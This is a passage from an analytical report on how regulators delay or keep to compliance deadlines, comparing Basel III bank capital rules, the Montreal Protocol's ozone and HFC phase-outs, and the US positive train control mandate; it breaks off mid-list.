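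In March 2020 the Basel Committee's oversight body postponed the final Basel III rules by a year, to January 2023, so that banks and supervisors could deal with the pandemic. It also moved the full output floor to 2028. The delay was unrelated to the merits of the rules and left their content unchanged. Every member got the same new date, but few of the largest jurisdictions met it.

| Jurisdiction | Planned or actual start | Position in December 2026 |
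|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2023 | In force, but the government's supervisor has frozen the output floor |
| Japan | 2024 | In force |
| European Union | 2025 | In force except for the trading book, due in January 2027 with an offset until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | January 2025, then July 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Due on 1 January 2027, with internal models for trading risk a year later |
| United States | July 2025 in the 2023 proposal | Not adopted |

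In October 2021 the European Commission proposed to apply the rules from 2025. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had warned for months against any further delay. The Commission also softened the rules. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, had estimated in 2020 that the Committee's text would raise required capital by 18.5 per cent. The Commission expected its own version to raise it by 6.4 to 8.4 per cent by 2030, mainly because it gave banks temporary relief for low-risk mortgages and for loans to companies without a credit rating.

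The British supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), moved the start date of its rules three times but changed their content much less. *PS1/26* (2026), which contains the final rules, reports no substantive changes since the near-final text of 2023 to 2025 except for trading risk, and the PRA calculates that those changes do not materially alter banks' risk-weighted assets. When it postponed the start to 2027, the PRA also shortened the phase-in of the output floor, so the full floor still applies from January 2030. That end date worked as a long-stop date, and the later start did not weaken the final rules. But the rules were modest even at full strength, since the PRA had estimated that they would raise major banks' required capital by less than 1 per cent.

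### Three American versions

American regulators published their first proposal in July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Banks would have begun complying in July 2025 and complied in full by July 2028. *Basel III endgame* (Tran, 2025) reports that the proposal would have raised the CET1 requirement for large and complex banks by 16 per cent. Banking Dive reports that the increase for the biggest banks would have been 19 per cent.

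The banks objected that the proposal went beyond the international standard and that it counted some risks twice because the Fed's annual stress tests already covered them. In September 2024, Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, outlined a version that would have raised the biggest banks' requirement by 9 per cent. The agencies never issued it. After the change of administration in 2025, Michelle Bowman, who was more sympathetic to the banks, took over Barr's post.

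On 19 March 2026 the agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026) and issued three new ones. Barr, still on the board, cast the only vote against them. The memorandum that accompanied the vote contains the Fed staff's estimates (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, 2026).

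| Version | Change in required CET1 capital | Banks covered by the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of July 2023 | +19% | The biggest |
| Outline of September 2024 | +9% | The biggest |
| Proposal of March 2026, Basel rules only | +1.4% | The largest and most international |
| With the lower surcharge for systemically important banks | −2.4% | The same |
| With proposed changes to the stress tests | −4.8% | The same |

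The groups of banks differ slightly from row to row, and the earlier estimates did not include changes to the stress tests. These differences do not explain the change from a 19 per cent rise to a fall of almost 5 per cent. In the United States, the delay came with larger changes to the content of the rules.

The Basel row is misleading on its own. The international rules raise requirements for trading, but the Fed proposed to cut the losses it assumes for trading and operational risk (fraud, lawsuits and failed systems) in its stress tests, which would offset most of the increase. Fed staff expected the requirement for the two risks to change little overall. The *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) gives a calculation that the trading-risk and stress-test changes together would lower the largest banks' overall requirement by 5.8 per cent. Both may be right,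 because the staff's estimate includes operational risk and Barr's may not.

The proposals also changed the output floor for trading risk, the clearest of the more than 20 material departures that Barr counted as weakening the international standard. The Basel Committee wrote the floor to limit how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Under it, a bank's requirement cannot fall below a set share of the standard formula's result. The American proposal would instead make that result a ceiling, so a bank whose models produce a higher requirement could use the formula's lower one.

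One part of the package would instead tighten the rules. Silicon Valley Bank failed after losses on its bonds that its regulatory capital did not reflect. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets would have to count most such losses on bonds they hold for possible sale, with the change phased in over five years. Kress objects that a bank could still avoid the rule by classifying its bonds as held to maturity, as Silicon Valley Bank did with billions of dollars of bonds.

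The agencies proposed no start date. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk departments find it hard to get money for preparations without one. Kleit's firms would behave the same way, and the underfunding will make the next request for more time easier to justify. In June, trade groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Fed should adopt the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

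### The trading book in the European Union

The EU introduced the new trading-book rules in two stages. Banks first had to report what the rules would require of them, which let supervisors see their progress and lawmakers correct the text. The binding requirement was due to take effect in January 2025 with the rest of the package.

The 2024 law also let the Commission postpone the rules by up to two years, and amend them for up to three years, if other countries departed significantly from the standard. The Commission postponed them twice, first to January 2026 (in 2024) and then to January 2027 (in 2025), which used up the two years. In June 2026 it used its power to amend them, as it explains in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026).

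Under this measure the rules start in January 2027, but a bank whose requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that cancels the increase until the end of 2029. If the new rules raised a bank's requirement for trading from 100 to 130, the bank could multiply 130 by about 0.77 to return to 100. Each bank has its own multiplier, recalibrated every three months. The measure also turns a test of banks' models into a monitoring exercise and relaxes the rules for risks with little price data. The Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object.

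The two-year limit formally held, but it did not work as a long-stop date because it applied only to the rule's start date. The same article let the Commission cancel the rule's effect for three more years. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe welcomed the measure on behalf of the banks and called it a delay in the title of its press release (AFME, 2026).

The Commission decided whether to grant relief by looking at foreign governments, not at the banks. A bank that had built its systems by 2025 got the same treatment as one that had done nothing, which is the unfairness Judge Leventhal feared in the car case. The delay also made compliance harder. The Commission acknowledges that data companies have been slow to build services that would help banks show their risks are measurable, because few banks anywhere use the new models and major jurisdictions have put off the rules. It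 then cited the lack of these services as one reason for relaxing the requirement.

### How one delay justified the next

The sequence began with the EU's decision in 2021 to delay Basel III. The trade publication Risk.net warned in *EU's Basel III delay invites all to play for time* that the Commission had given every other government an excuse to delay, and that the Bank of England was already hinting it would miss the 2023 deadline. It added that the Commission had imposed the derivatives part of the package well ahead of schedule that June, so it could be firm with banks when it chose. Industry sources soon expected American regulators to wait until 2025 to match the EU and Japan, according to *US banks anticipate delay to Basel III implementation*.

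In September 2023 the PRA moved the start of its capital rules to July 2025, the date in the American proposal. When that proposal stalled, the EU postponed its trading-book rules in 2024 because the United States had not made clear when or how it would act. The PRA postponed its whole package in January 2025, citing uncertainty about other jurisdictions and British competitiveness. A few weeks later the Canadian supervisor froze its output floor, citing American tariffs and slow progress elsewhere. The EU then postponed its trading-book rules again.

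Each government could correctly point out that another was late. Suppose every country would prefer that all adopt the rules, because the system would be safer, but a country that adopts them alone loses some business to foreign banks. Each country will then adopt if it expects the others to and wait if it doesn't, so one credible announcement of delay can change what they all expect. The rule can stall this way even if no country wants a weaker one. This is most likely in trading, because a bank can book a derivative in New York almost as easily as in Paris.

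The fear of putting domestic banks at a disadvantage seems to vary by country and line of business. Canada and Japan adopted the trading-book rules without waiting for the United States, and the EU adopted the other rules in 2025. After 2010, comparisons between countries had instead encouraged stricter rules, because investors rewarded banks that looked safer than their foreign rivals and several supervisors wanted to be seen exceeding the minimum.

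After the United States proposed a softer rule in March 2026, other jurisdictions began to reconsider the content of their rules as well as the dates. *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026) reports that the Bank of England official David Bailey expected an international consensus on models, and that the UK was reviewing American and EU proposals before settling its own rules. In May, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would start work on lasting changes to match the United States. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that in September bankers at the Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already have to follow the new rules, thought their regulators could still adopt the softer version.

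Yet the relief may do little to achieve its purpose. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expected a reform based on the American one to persuade only a few more trading desks to use internal models.

### Correction or competitive weakening

Regulators who favour the softer rules say they are correcting errors. The surcharge for systemically important American banks is the best test of that claim because both sides accept the same facts. The Fed calculates the surcharge from a score with fixed coefficients, so economic growth and inflation raise the score even if a bank's share of the risk has not changed. Adjusting for that is reasonable, and Barr said he could support a principled update.

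The dispute is sharper over short-term wholesale funding, money that banks borrow from other financial firms and may have to repay within days. The Fed intended this funding to account for 20 per cent of the score, but it accounts for about 30, and Fed staff propose to restore the original share. Barr replies that the share is higher because banks rely on such funding more than the Fed had realised, and that this reliance has grown from about 30 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40 per cent in 2024. If the purpose was to make banks hold capital against a risk, a larger risk should require more capital. Barr's argument is stronger, since nothing in the original reasoning suggests that the Fed cared about the share for its own sake.

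The second defence concerns the cost of credit. Miran (2026), in the *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Stephen I. Miran*, argues that the burden on banks harms the wider economy by reducing lending. Fed staff add that high requirements may have pushed mortgage business to firms outside bank regulation. Berg and colleagues found little support for the general claim in the research on Basel III. Most studies show that higher capital ratios do not reduce lending and may raise it slightly, because a safer bank can borrow more cheaply. Kress notes that American banks' share of credit rose between 2011 and 2016 as the first Basel III increases took effect.

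This evidence covers increases from a very low starting point, so it does not show whether a further rise from about 13 per cent, the recent ratio of the largest American banks, would cost as little. It gives even less reason to expect a cut to increase lending. In the first quarter of 2026 the largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares, which Kress attributes to the expected cuts.

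European governments rely mostly on the level-playing-field argument. President Emmanuel Macron said in 2024 that the EU could not be the only region to apply the Basel rules. Berg and colleagues reply that requirements would rise more in the EU than in the United States because European banks had benefited from more lenient use of models. European banks look better capitalised than those in the Americas by risk-weighted ratios, but worse by the leverage ratio, which models cannot influence (5.0 per cent against 5.8 for the largest banks). On this view, the package would have removed an advantage that European banks already had.

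Industry pressure is easy to document in both the United States and Europe. Tran attributes the retreat from the 2023 proposal to the objections of large American banks, and describes European banks pressing for delay once the American rules were in doubt. Carpenter and Moss would also ask how much of the change this pressure explains, which researchers have tried to measure for bank lobbying in general. By the later retreat, an election had replaced the officials in charge with others who wanted looser rules across the economy. The case for capture is therefore stronger for the first retreat, which cut the proposed increase in capital requirements from 19 per cent to 9, because the same officials were still in office and had just seen several banks fail. Some of the banks' objections about counting risks twice were sound, though.

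If there was capture, it was weak. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) acknowledges that capital in the banking system would fall modestly, but banks would still have far more than before the crisis, and the 2010 ratios remain in place.

The banks' position on timing also changed with the rule's content. Tran reported in May 2025 that large American banks had begun arguing for quick adoption of a softened package, before a future administration could write a stricter one. A year later, their trade groups were asking for a compliance date no earlier than 2028. The banks had gained from postponing adoption while the rule was strict, but once it was lenient they gained from quick adoption and late enforcement.

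## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments could delay the Basel bank rules because other governments had, and the Basel Committee could not enforce a deadline. The governments that set out to protect the ozone layer in the 1980s faced a similar problem. A country that restricted the harmful chemicals alone would lose business to its neighbours, while the whole world shared the benefit. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed on 16 September 1987, set binding deadlines for its members (the "parties") and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 it also paid poorer countries to comply. The parties met most of the deadlines and brought them forward several times.

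Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, would drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine that destroys it. In 1985 British scientists reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly even after production stops.

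### How the parties tightened the schedule

The 1987 treaty was modest, limiting CFCs and halons without requiring any country to give them up. Developed countries had to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut them to 20 per cent below those levels in 1993 and 50 per cent below in 1998. They had to freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

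The parties can add a new chemical by adopting an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by adopting an "adjustment", which needs no ratification. Under the treaty's Article 2, quoted in the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

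They used adjustments in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, and added two solvents by amendment.

| Chemical | 1987 treaty | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 50% cut in 1998 | End in 2000 | End in 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze in 1992 | End in 2000 | End in 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Not covered | End in 2000 | End in 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | Not covered | End in 2005 | End in 1996 |

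The London adjustments, agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the parties' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Ratifying an amendment takes much longer. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers a newer family of chemicals, in 2016, and ten years later 23 of the 198 parties had not ratified it.

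Adjustments also gave companies less to gain by waiting. Most of California's reviews of its electric car quotas eased the requirements, which gave carmakers a reason to hold out, whereas the early reviews of the ozone treaty moved deadlines earlier. A company that put off investing in 1990, hoping the 2000 deadline would slip, learned in 1992 that the deadline was now 1996.

The parties base their adjustments on assessments by three expert panels, which cover the science, the environmental effects, and technology and economics. The treaty requires a new assessment at least every four years. The technology panel's committees include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, as well as from rival suppliers. This mix helps guard against capture, because a company that said a use had no substitute could be contradicted by one already selling the substitute. Edward Parson argued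 in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that these technical assessments did much to make the later cuts possible. The assessments also treated each use separately, so the difficulty of replacing CFCs in asthma inhalers, which kept an exemption for years after 1996, did not delay the end of CFCs in refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it costly for countries to stay out. Parties had to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993, and later banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the remaining ones had fewer places to buy or sell these goods.

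### The developing countries' ten years

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years, at a time when Americans were using more than a kilogram each. The developing countries had done little to cause the damage, and their governments did not want to pay for new factories to repair it. China and India stayed out at first.

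In London the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching a factory or a repair trade to a substitute. An executive committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries approves the spending. The first three-year budget was up to $240 million, of which $80 million depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

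In 1995 the parties added a paragraph to the treaty that fixed the developing countries' schedule (Parties to the Montreal Protocol, 1996). These countries would follow the London dates with ten years added, instead of the faster Copenhagen dates. They had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999, cut it by 50 per cent in 2005 and 85 per cent in 2007, and end it in 2010, 14 years after the developed countries.

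The intermediate steps gave governments targets to enforce long before 2010, and the Fund could make its payments depend on meeting them. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production, in yearly instalments that depended on independent checks that output had stayed within that year's limit. China closed its last licensed plants for general uses in 2007, more than two years early. Banks also acted early, but they did so because investors were watching them, whereas China would have lost payments if it fell behind.

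The grace period enabled smuggling. Developing countries could still legally produce CFCs after 1996, and smugglers sold some of them in the United States, where old air conditioners still needed them. Russia, which had no grace period, told the parties in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. It ended production only in 2000, after other governments helped pay to close its plants.

The parties repeated the pattern with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone much less than CFCs and replaced them in many air conditioners and foams. They agreed in Copenhagen to cap HCFCs and phase them out in developed countries by 2030. The original cap equalled a country's HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 3.1 per cent of its CFC consumption that year. In 1995 they cut the CFC percentage to 2.8 (Parties to the Montreal Protocol, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

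Developing countries at first had only two HCFC deadlines, a freeze in 2016 and a full phase-out in 2040. California's 1996 bargain had the same flaw, with no steps between a few demonstration cars and a 10 per cent quota. In 2007, with HCFC use growing fast in Asia, the parties added cuts between the two dates.

| Group | Before 2007 | After 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 65% cut in 2010, 90% in 2015, 99.5% in 2020, end in 2030 | 75% cut in 2010, 90% in 2015, 99.5% in 2020, end in 2030 |
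| Developing countries | Freeze in 2016, end in 2040 | Freeze in 2013, cuts of 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 and 97.5% in 2030, end in 2040 |

The small amounts still allowed after 2020 and 2030 are mainly for repairing existing equipment. A developing country must now meet six deadlines. Previously, it could have done almost nothing until the late 2030s and then asked for more time.

### DuPont and the substitutes

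DuPont, the American company that had developed CFCs with General Motors, made about a quarter of the world's supply in the 1980s. It had said in 1975 that it would stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by damaging the ozone layer, but it disputed that such evidence existed. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further American regulation seemed unlikely. It could make alternatives, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers would not pay more for a chemical that cooled a refrigerator no better.

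The lack of a rule kept substitutes for CFCs off the market. In 1986 DuPont and the industry's lobbying coalition, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, supported an international limit on growth in CFC production. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, but it still opposed steep cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Eleven days later a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

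People disagree about why DuPont changed its position. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation suited the company's commercial strategy. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, while the substitutes were harder to make and promised better margins. DuPont fits the model in which a firm with a lead gains from a rule that raises its rivals' costs. But this explanation doesn't easily account for the chairman's letter. It came only three weeks before the announcement, when the company had known its costs and its lead for years. The new science probably convinced DuPont that strict limits were coming whatever it said, and its position in substitutes made them easier to accept.

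A fixed date helped producers of substitutes because they knew when customers would have to switch and could decide how large a factory to build. It also helped buyers, since a refrigerator maker redesigning its compressors did not have to worry that a competitor would keep using cheap CFCs. Some users found that they needed no substitute. Many electronics companies that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs changed to water or to soldering methods that left nothing to clean.

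Producers and building owners who had complied early with the CFC deadline by switching to HCFCs then had a stake in delaying the HCFC deadline. They wanted to use their equipment for its full life, so they pressed for a long phase-out schedule.

### Methyl bromide and the critical-use test

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers injected into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries or tomatoes. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed that developed countries would end its use in 2005 and developing countries in 2015. The United States' own clean air law would have ended production in 2001, but Congress moved the date to 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2004). American production then had to fall by 50 per cent in 2001 and 70 per cent in 2003, measured against the 1991 baseline (EPA, 1999).

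The 1997 decision exempted "critical" uses after 2005. A government could nominate a use if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show that growers were trying to reduce their use and emissions, that stocks were insufficient, and that research on alternatives was under way. The government first judged whether its own growers qualified. A technical committee of the treaty's technology panel then reviewed the request and recommended a quantity, and the parties voted on it. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, each round could take up to three years. The United States received more than half of the total for the first year.

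| Year | Approved, % of 1991 baseline | Share of the US request approved | US request, % of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 37 | 95% | 39 |
| 2006 | 32 | 91% | 35 |
| 2007 | 26 | 90% | 29 |
| 2008 | 21 | 91% | 23 |
| 2009 | 16.7 | 86% | 19.5 |
| 2010 | 12.7 | 95% | 13.4 |
| 2011 | 8.1 | 86% | 9.4 |
| 2012 | 4.0 | 87% | 4.6 |
| 2013 | 2.2 | 88% | 2.5 |

The United States could therefore use more methyl bromide in 2005, the year use was supposed to end, than the 30 per cent it had been allowed to produce in 2004. The parties disagreed so strongly over these quantities that they held an extra meeting in March 2004. They capped new American production for 2005 at 30 per cent and required the rest to come from stocks. American companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, while the whole exemption for 2005 was about 9,500 tonnes. Some of that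 stock belonged to companies with other customers, but its size is hard to reconcile with the claim that growers needed new production.

The sociologist Brian Gareau, who observed the parties' meetings, gave the best-known critical account in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013). He argued that the treaty's purpose had changed, because governments had acted on incomplete evidence to prevent harm in the CFC years, whereas the critical-use test let them protect particular producers, above all California's strawberry growers, from losing market share. Under the test's "market disruption" wording, a grower's competitive position could justify using a banned chemical. The campaign group Beyond Pesticides called the exemption a "loophole".

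Defenders of the system point to the table, which shows the approved share falling every year. Every request had to go back to outside experts, who could ask what had changed since the last one. American growers used their last exemption in 2016, for about 1 per cent of the baseline. Crop use fell from about 60 million pounds in 1998 to 7.5 million in 2013, according to North Carolina's environmental department.

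The figures support this defence less directly than they appear to. Each year the parties approved between 86 and 95 per cent of what the United States had asked for, so the experts themselves removed little. Most of the fall came from smaller requests. The prospect of review may have led the United States to ask for less, or growers may have learned to use other fumigants.

The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine, such as fumigating timber before export, and sets no limit on it. Governments do not have to justify this use to the parties every year, and it has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide for two decades. Quarantine users may have fewer alternatives, since importing countries often insist on the gas, but the contrast with the first exemption still suggests that annual review mattered.

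Gareau's reading better explains how long the exemptions lasted. Farmers in Italy and Spain grew the same crops, and the European Union ended its critical uses by the end of 2008. American growers had different soils and pests, and California restricted some of the alternatives, but these differences probably do not fully explain why the American exemptions lasted eight years longer. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the growers acted and the policy moved in their favour, but their influence was weak in its final effect because the rule still reached its original strength, about 11 years late. A final deadline for critical uses would have shortened the delay, but the parties never set one.

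### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every government had formally ended general production of CFCs. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, which foam makers had used for insulation, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The rise was too fast to come from leaks in old buildings and refrigerators, so they concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

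Two lines of evidence pointed to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies in 2018 and reported that 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 another team, using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

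China had met its deadline early, and the Fund's auditors had checked that the licensed plants were closed. Neither prevented small, unlicensed producers from starting up later. The 2013 freeze in the HCFC schedule may have helped them by limiting supplies of the legal chemical that many foam makers had been using instead of CFC-11. Countries report their own production under the treaty, and nobody inspects at random. Fortunately, scientists can measure CFC-11 in the air far from the factory that releases it.

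That check has gaps because large parts of the world have no station close enough to locate a source. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed new stations but could not agree on arrangements for the countries that would host them, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce when they make an HCFC. Atmospheric measurements again imply higher HFC-23 emissions than governments report. The parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

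The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals, because the parties assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the ozone layer's slower recovery to emissions from this use. Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay full recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

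### When the ozone layer should recover

The Montreal Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their policies, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The main volume of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

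The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds and still expects recovery later this century. One of the scientists involved estimated that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant as they were in 2000.

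### Cutting the HFCs

The main substitutes for CFCs and HCFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment added them to the treaty in 2016, with a different schedule for each group of countries. The table is based on the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

| Group | Controls begin | Final cut |
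|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, the Gulf states and several others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Funding is less secure. The technology panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure, including $335 million left over from earlier years. If the Fund runs short, developing countries will have a good argument for postponing their first real cuts.

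The United States has kept its overall HFC schedule but postponed some of the rules that support it. A 2020 law requires the EPA to cut HFC production and consumption in line with the Kigali dates and lets it restrict HFCs in particular products. In 2023 the agency set limits on the warming power of refrigerants in new equipment, on a scale where carbon dioxide is 1. It proposed relaxing several of these limits in October 2025 and relaxed them in May 2026.

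- New supermarket systems may use refrigerants with values up to 1,400 until 1 January 2032, when the original limit of 150 or 300 returns.
- New cold storage warehouses may use values up to 700 until the same date.
- Some equipment for making computer chips has until 2030, and laboratory centrifuges have until 2028.
- Installers may use up home air conditioners made or imported before 2025, with no final date.

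For supermarkets and warehouses, the rule sets an interim limit and, unlike the silica postponement, a date when the full limit returns automatically. The interim limit for supermarkets rules out the refrigerant many of them used before, which has a global warming potential of about 3,900. But the interim limit is five to nine times the original, and a system that a shop installs in 2031 may run for 15 years or more.

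The EPA says the original dates left too little time and would have made grocery equipment unaffordable. Its *Final Rule* (2026) estimates savings of $976 million by 2050. The longer notice, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), shows that the agency did not quantify the extra HFC emissions or the losses of manufacturers that had already invested. The 2023 rule applied only when a shop bought new equipment, so no shop had to replace a working system.

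The strongest objections have come from the companies that make the equipment. Hillphoenix, which sells supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, told the EPA that it had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original dates (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). John Hurst, who heads the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, said the EPA was "rewarding the companies that did not invest". The Alliance lobbied for CFC producers in the 1980s under an earlier name. In June 2026, it and the main trade association for makers of cooling equipment sued the EPA over the delay. A group of states and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, filed their own suits in July (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*).

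An accusation of capture has to specify which industry captured the regulator. The EPA acted partly on petitions from regulated companies, and grocers stood to save money, but the administration had also ordered a broad programme of deregulation. The manufacturers are acting in their own interest when they argue against the delay, as DuPont was when it argued for limits on CFCs. Their investment is better evidence than their arguments, because it shows that several companies thought they could meet the original dates.

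The relief may also cost grocers more than the EPA expects. The national cap on HFCs will keep falling, to 30 per cent of the baseline in 2029, while shops that install HFC systems until 2032 will need the gas to fill and repair them. Hillphoenix warned that the delay would raise refrigerant prices, and the EPA lists effects on the HFC market among the costs it did not calculate. If prices rise sharply, grocers who relied on the extension will have a reason to ask Congress to loosen the cap as well. Cheuk (2026) reports in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* that the manufacturers have asked the appeals court to speed up their case, which could bring a ruling in 2027.

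## Train control and chemical plant safety in the United States

The EPA gave supermarkets until 2032 to change refrigerants without requiring any shop to show that it needed the time. Congress required more in 2015, when it gave American railways longer to install positive train control, which brakes a train if its driver fails to. Railways that wanted the full extension had to meet written criteria, and the system was running on every required line two days before the final deadline. In 2017 the EPA postponed a rule on accidents at chemical plants and required nothing of the plants in return. A court struck down the delay, but most of the rule never took effect.

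### Why the railways were late

Positive train control sends a locomotive's computer the speed limits ahead and the point where the train must stop. If the driver ignores a warning, the computer applies the brakes. The system can prevent collisions between trains, derailments at excessive speed, and accidents in which a train enters a work zone or runs through a switch left in the wrong position. In 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, first recommended that regulators study automatic train control.

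In September 2008 a commuter train collided head-on with a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Five weeks later the president signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines that carried chemicals poisonous to breathe.

The railways had a strong financial reason to hope for relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports that in 2009 the safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, expected installation to cost more than $10 billion and maintenance $850 million a year, for safety benefits worth $90 million a year. The version that most railways chose offered them little commercial gain and would not protect trespassers or people struck at road crossings, who accounted for 95 per cent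 of rail deaths in the decade to February 2016. An honest regulator could have argued for repeal on these figures.

Even so, the large railways spent heavily. By the end of 2016, CSX had spent $1.8 billion of an expected $2.4 billion, and Union Pacific $2.3 billion of $2.9 billion. These totals include spending from the year after the extension, so they don't show exactly how much the companies had invested when they asked for it. But firms counting on repeal would hardly have spent three-quarters of the cost.

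Much of the difficulty was technical. Railways run trains on each other's tracks, so each company's equipment had to work with the others'. They also needed radio spectrum in crowded cities and new software in their control centres. In February 2013 a federal official could name only four railways that might be on schedule. By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railways reviewed in GAO's *Positive Train Control* expected to finish one to five years late.

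### The tests for extra time

In October 2015, two months before the train control deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018. Several railways had warned that they would otherwise stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals. Each railway had to file a new plan with yearly totals for equipment, spectrum and staff training, and report its progress every year. The regulator could fine a railway for missing a milestone in its own plan, and it fined several. In 2018 the maximum was about $28,000 a day for each violation. In 1973, by contrast, Chrysler's regulator had no penalty smaller than one that might close the company.

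A railway could have up to two more years, to the end of 2020, if by the end of 2018 it had:

- installed all the equipment and acquired the spectrum it needed;
- trained its employees;
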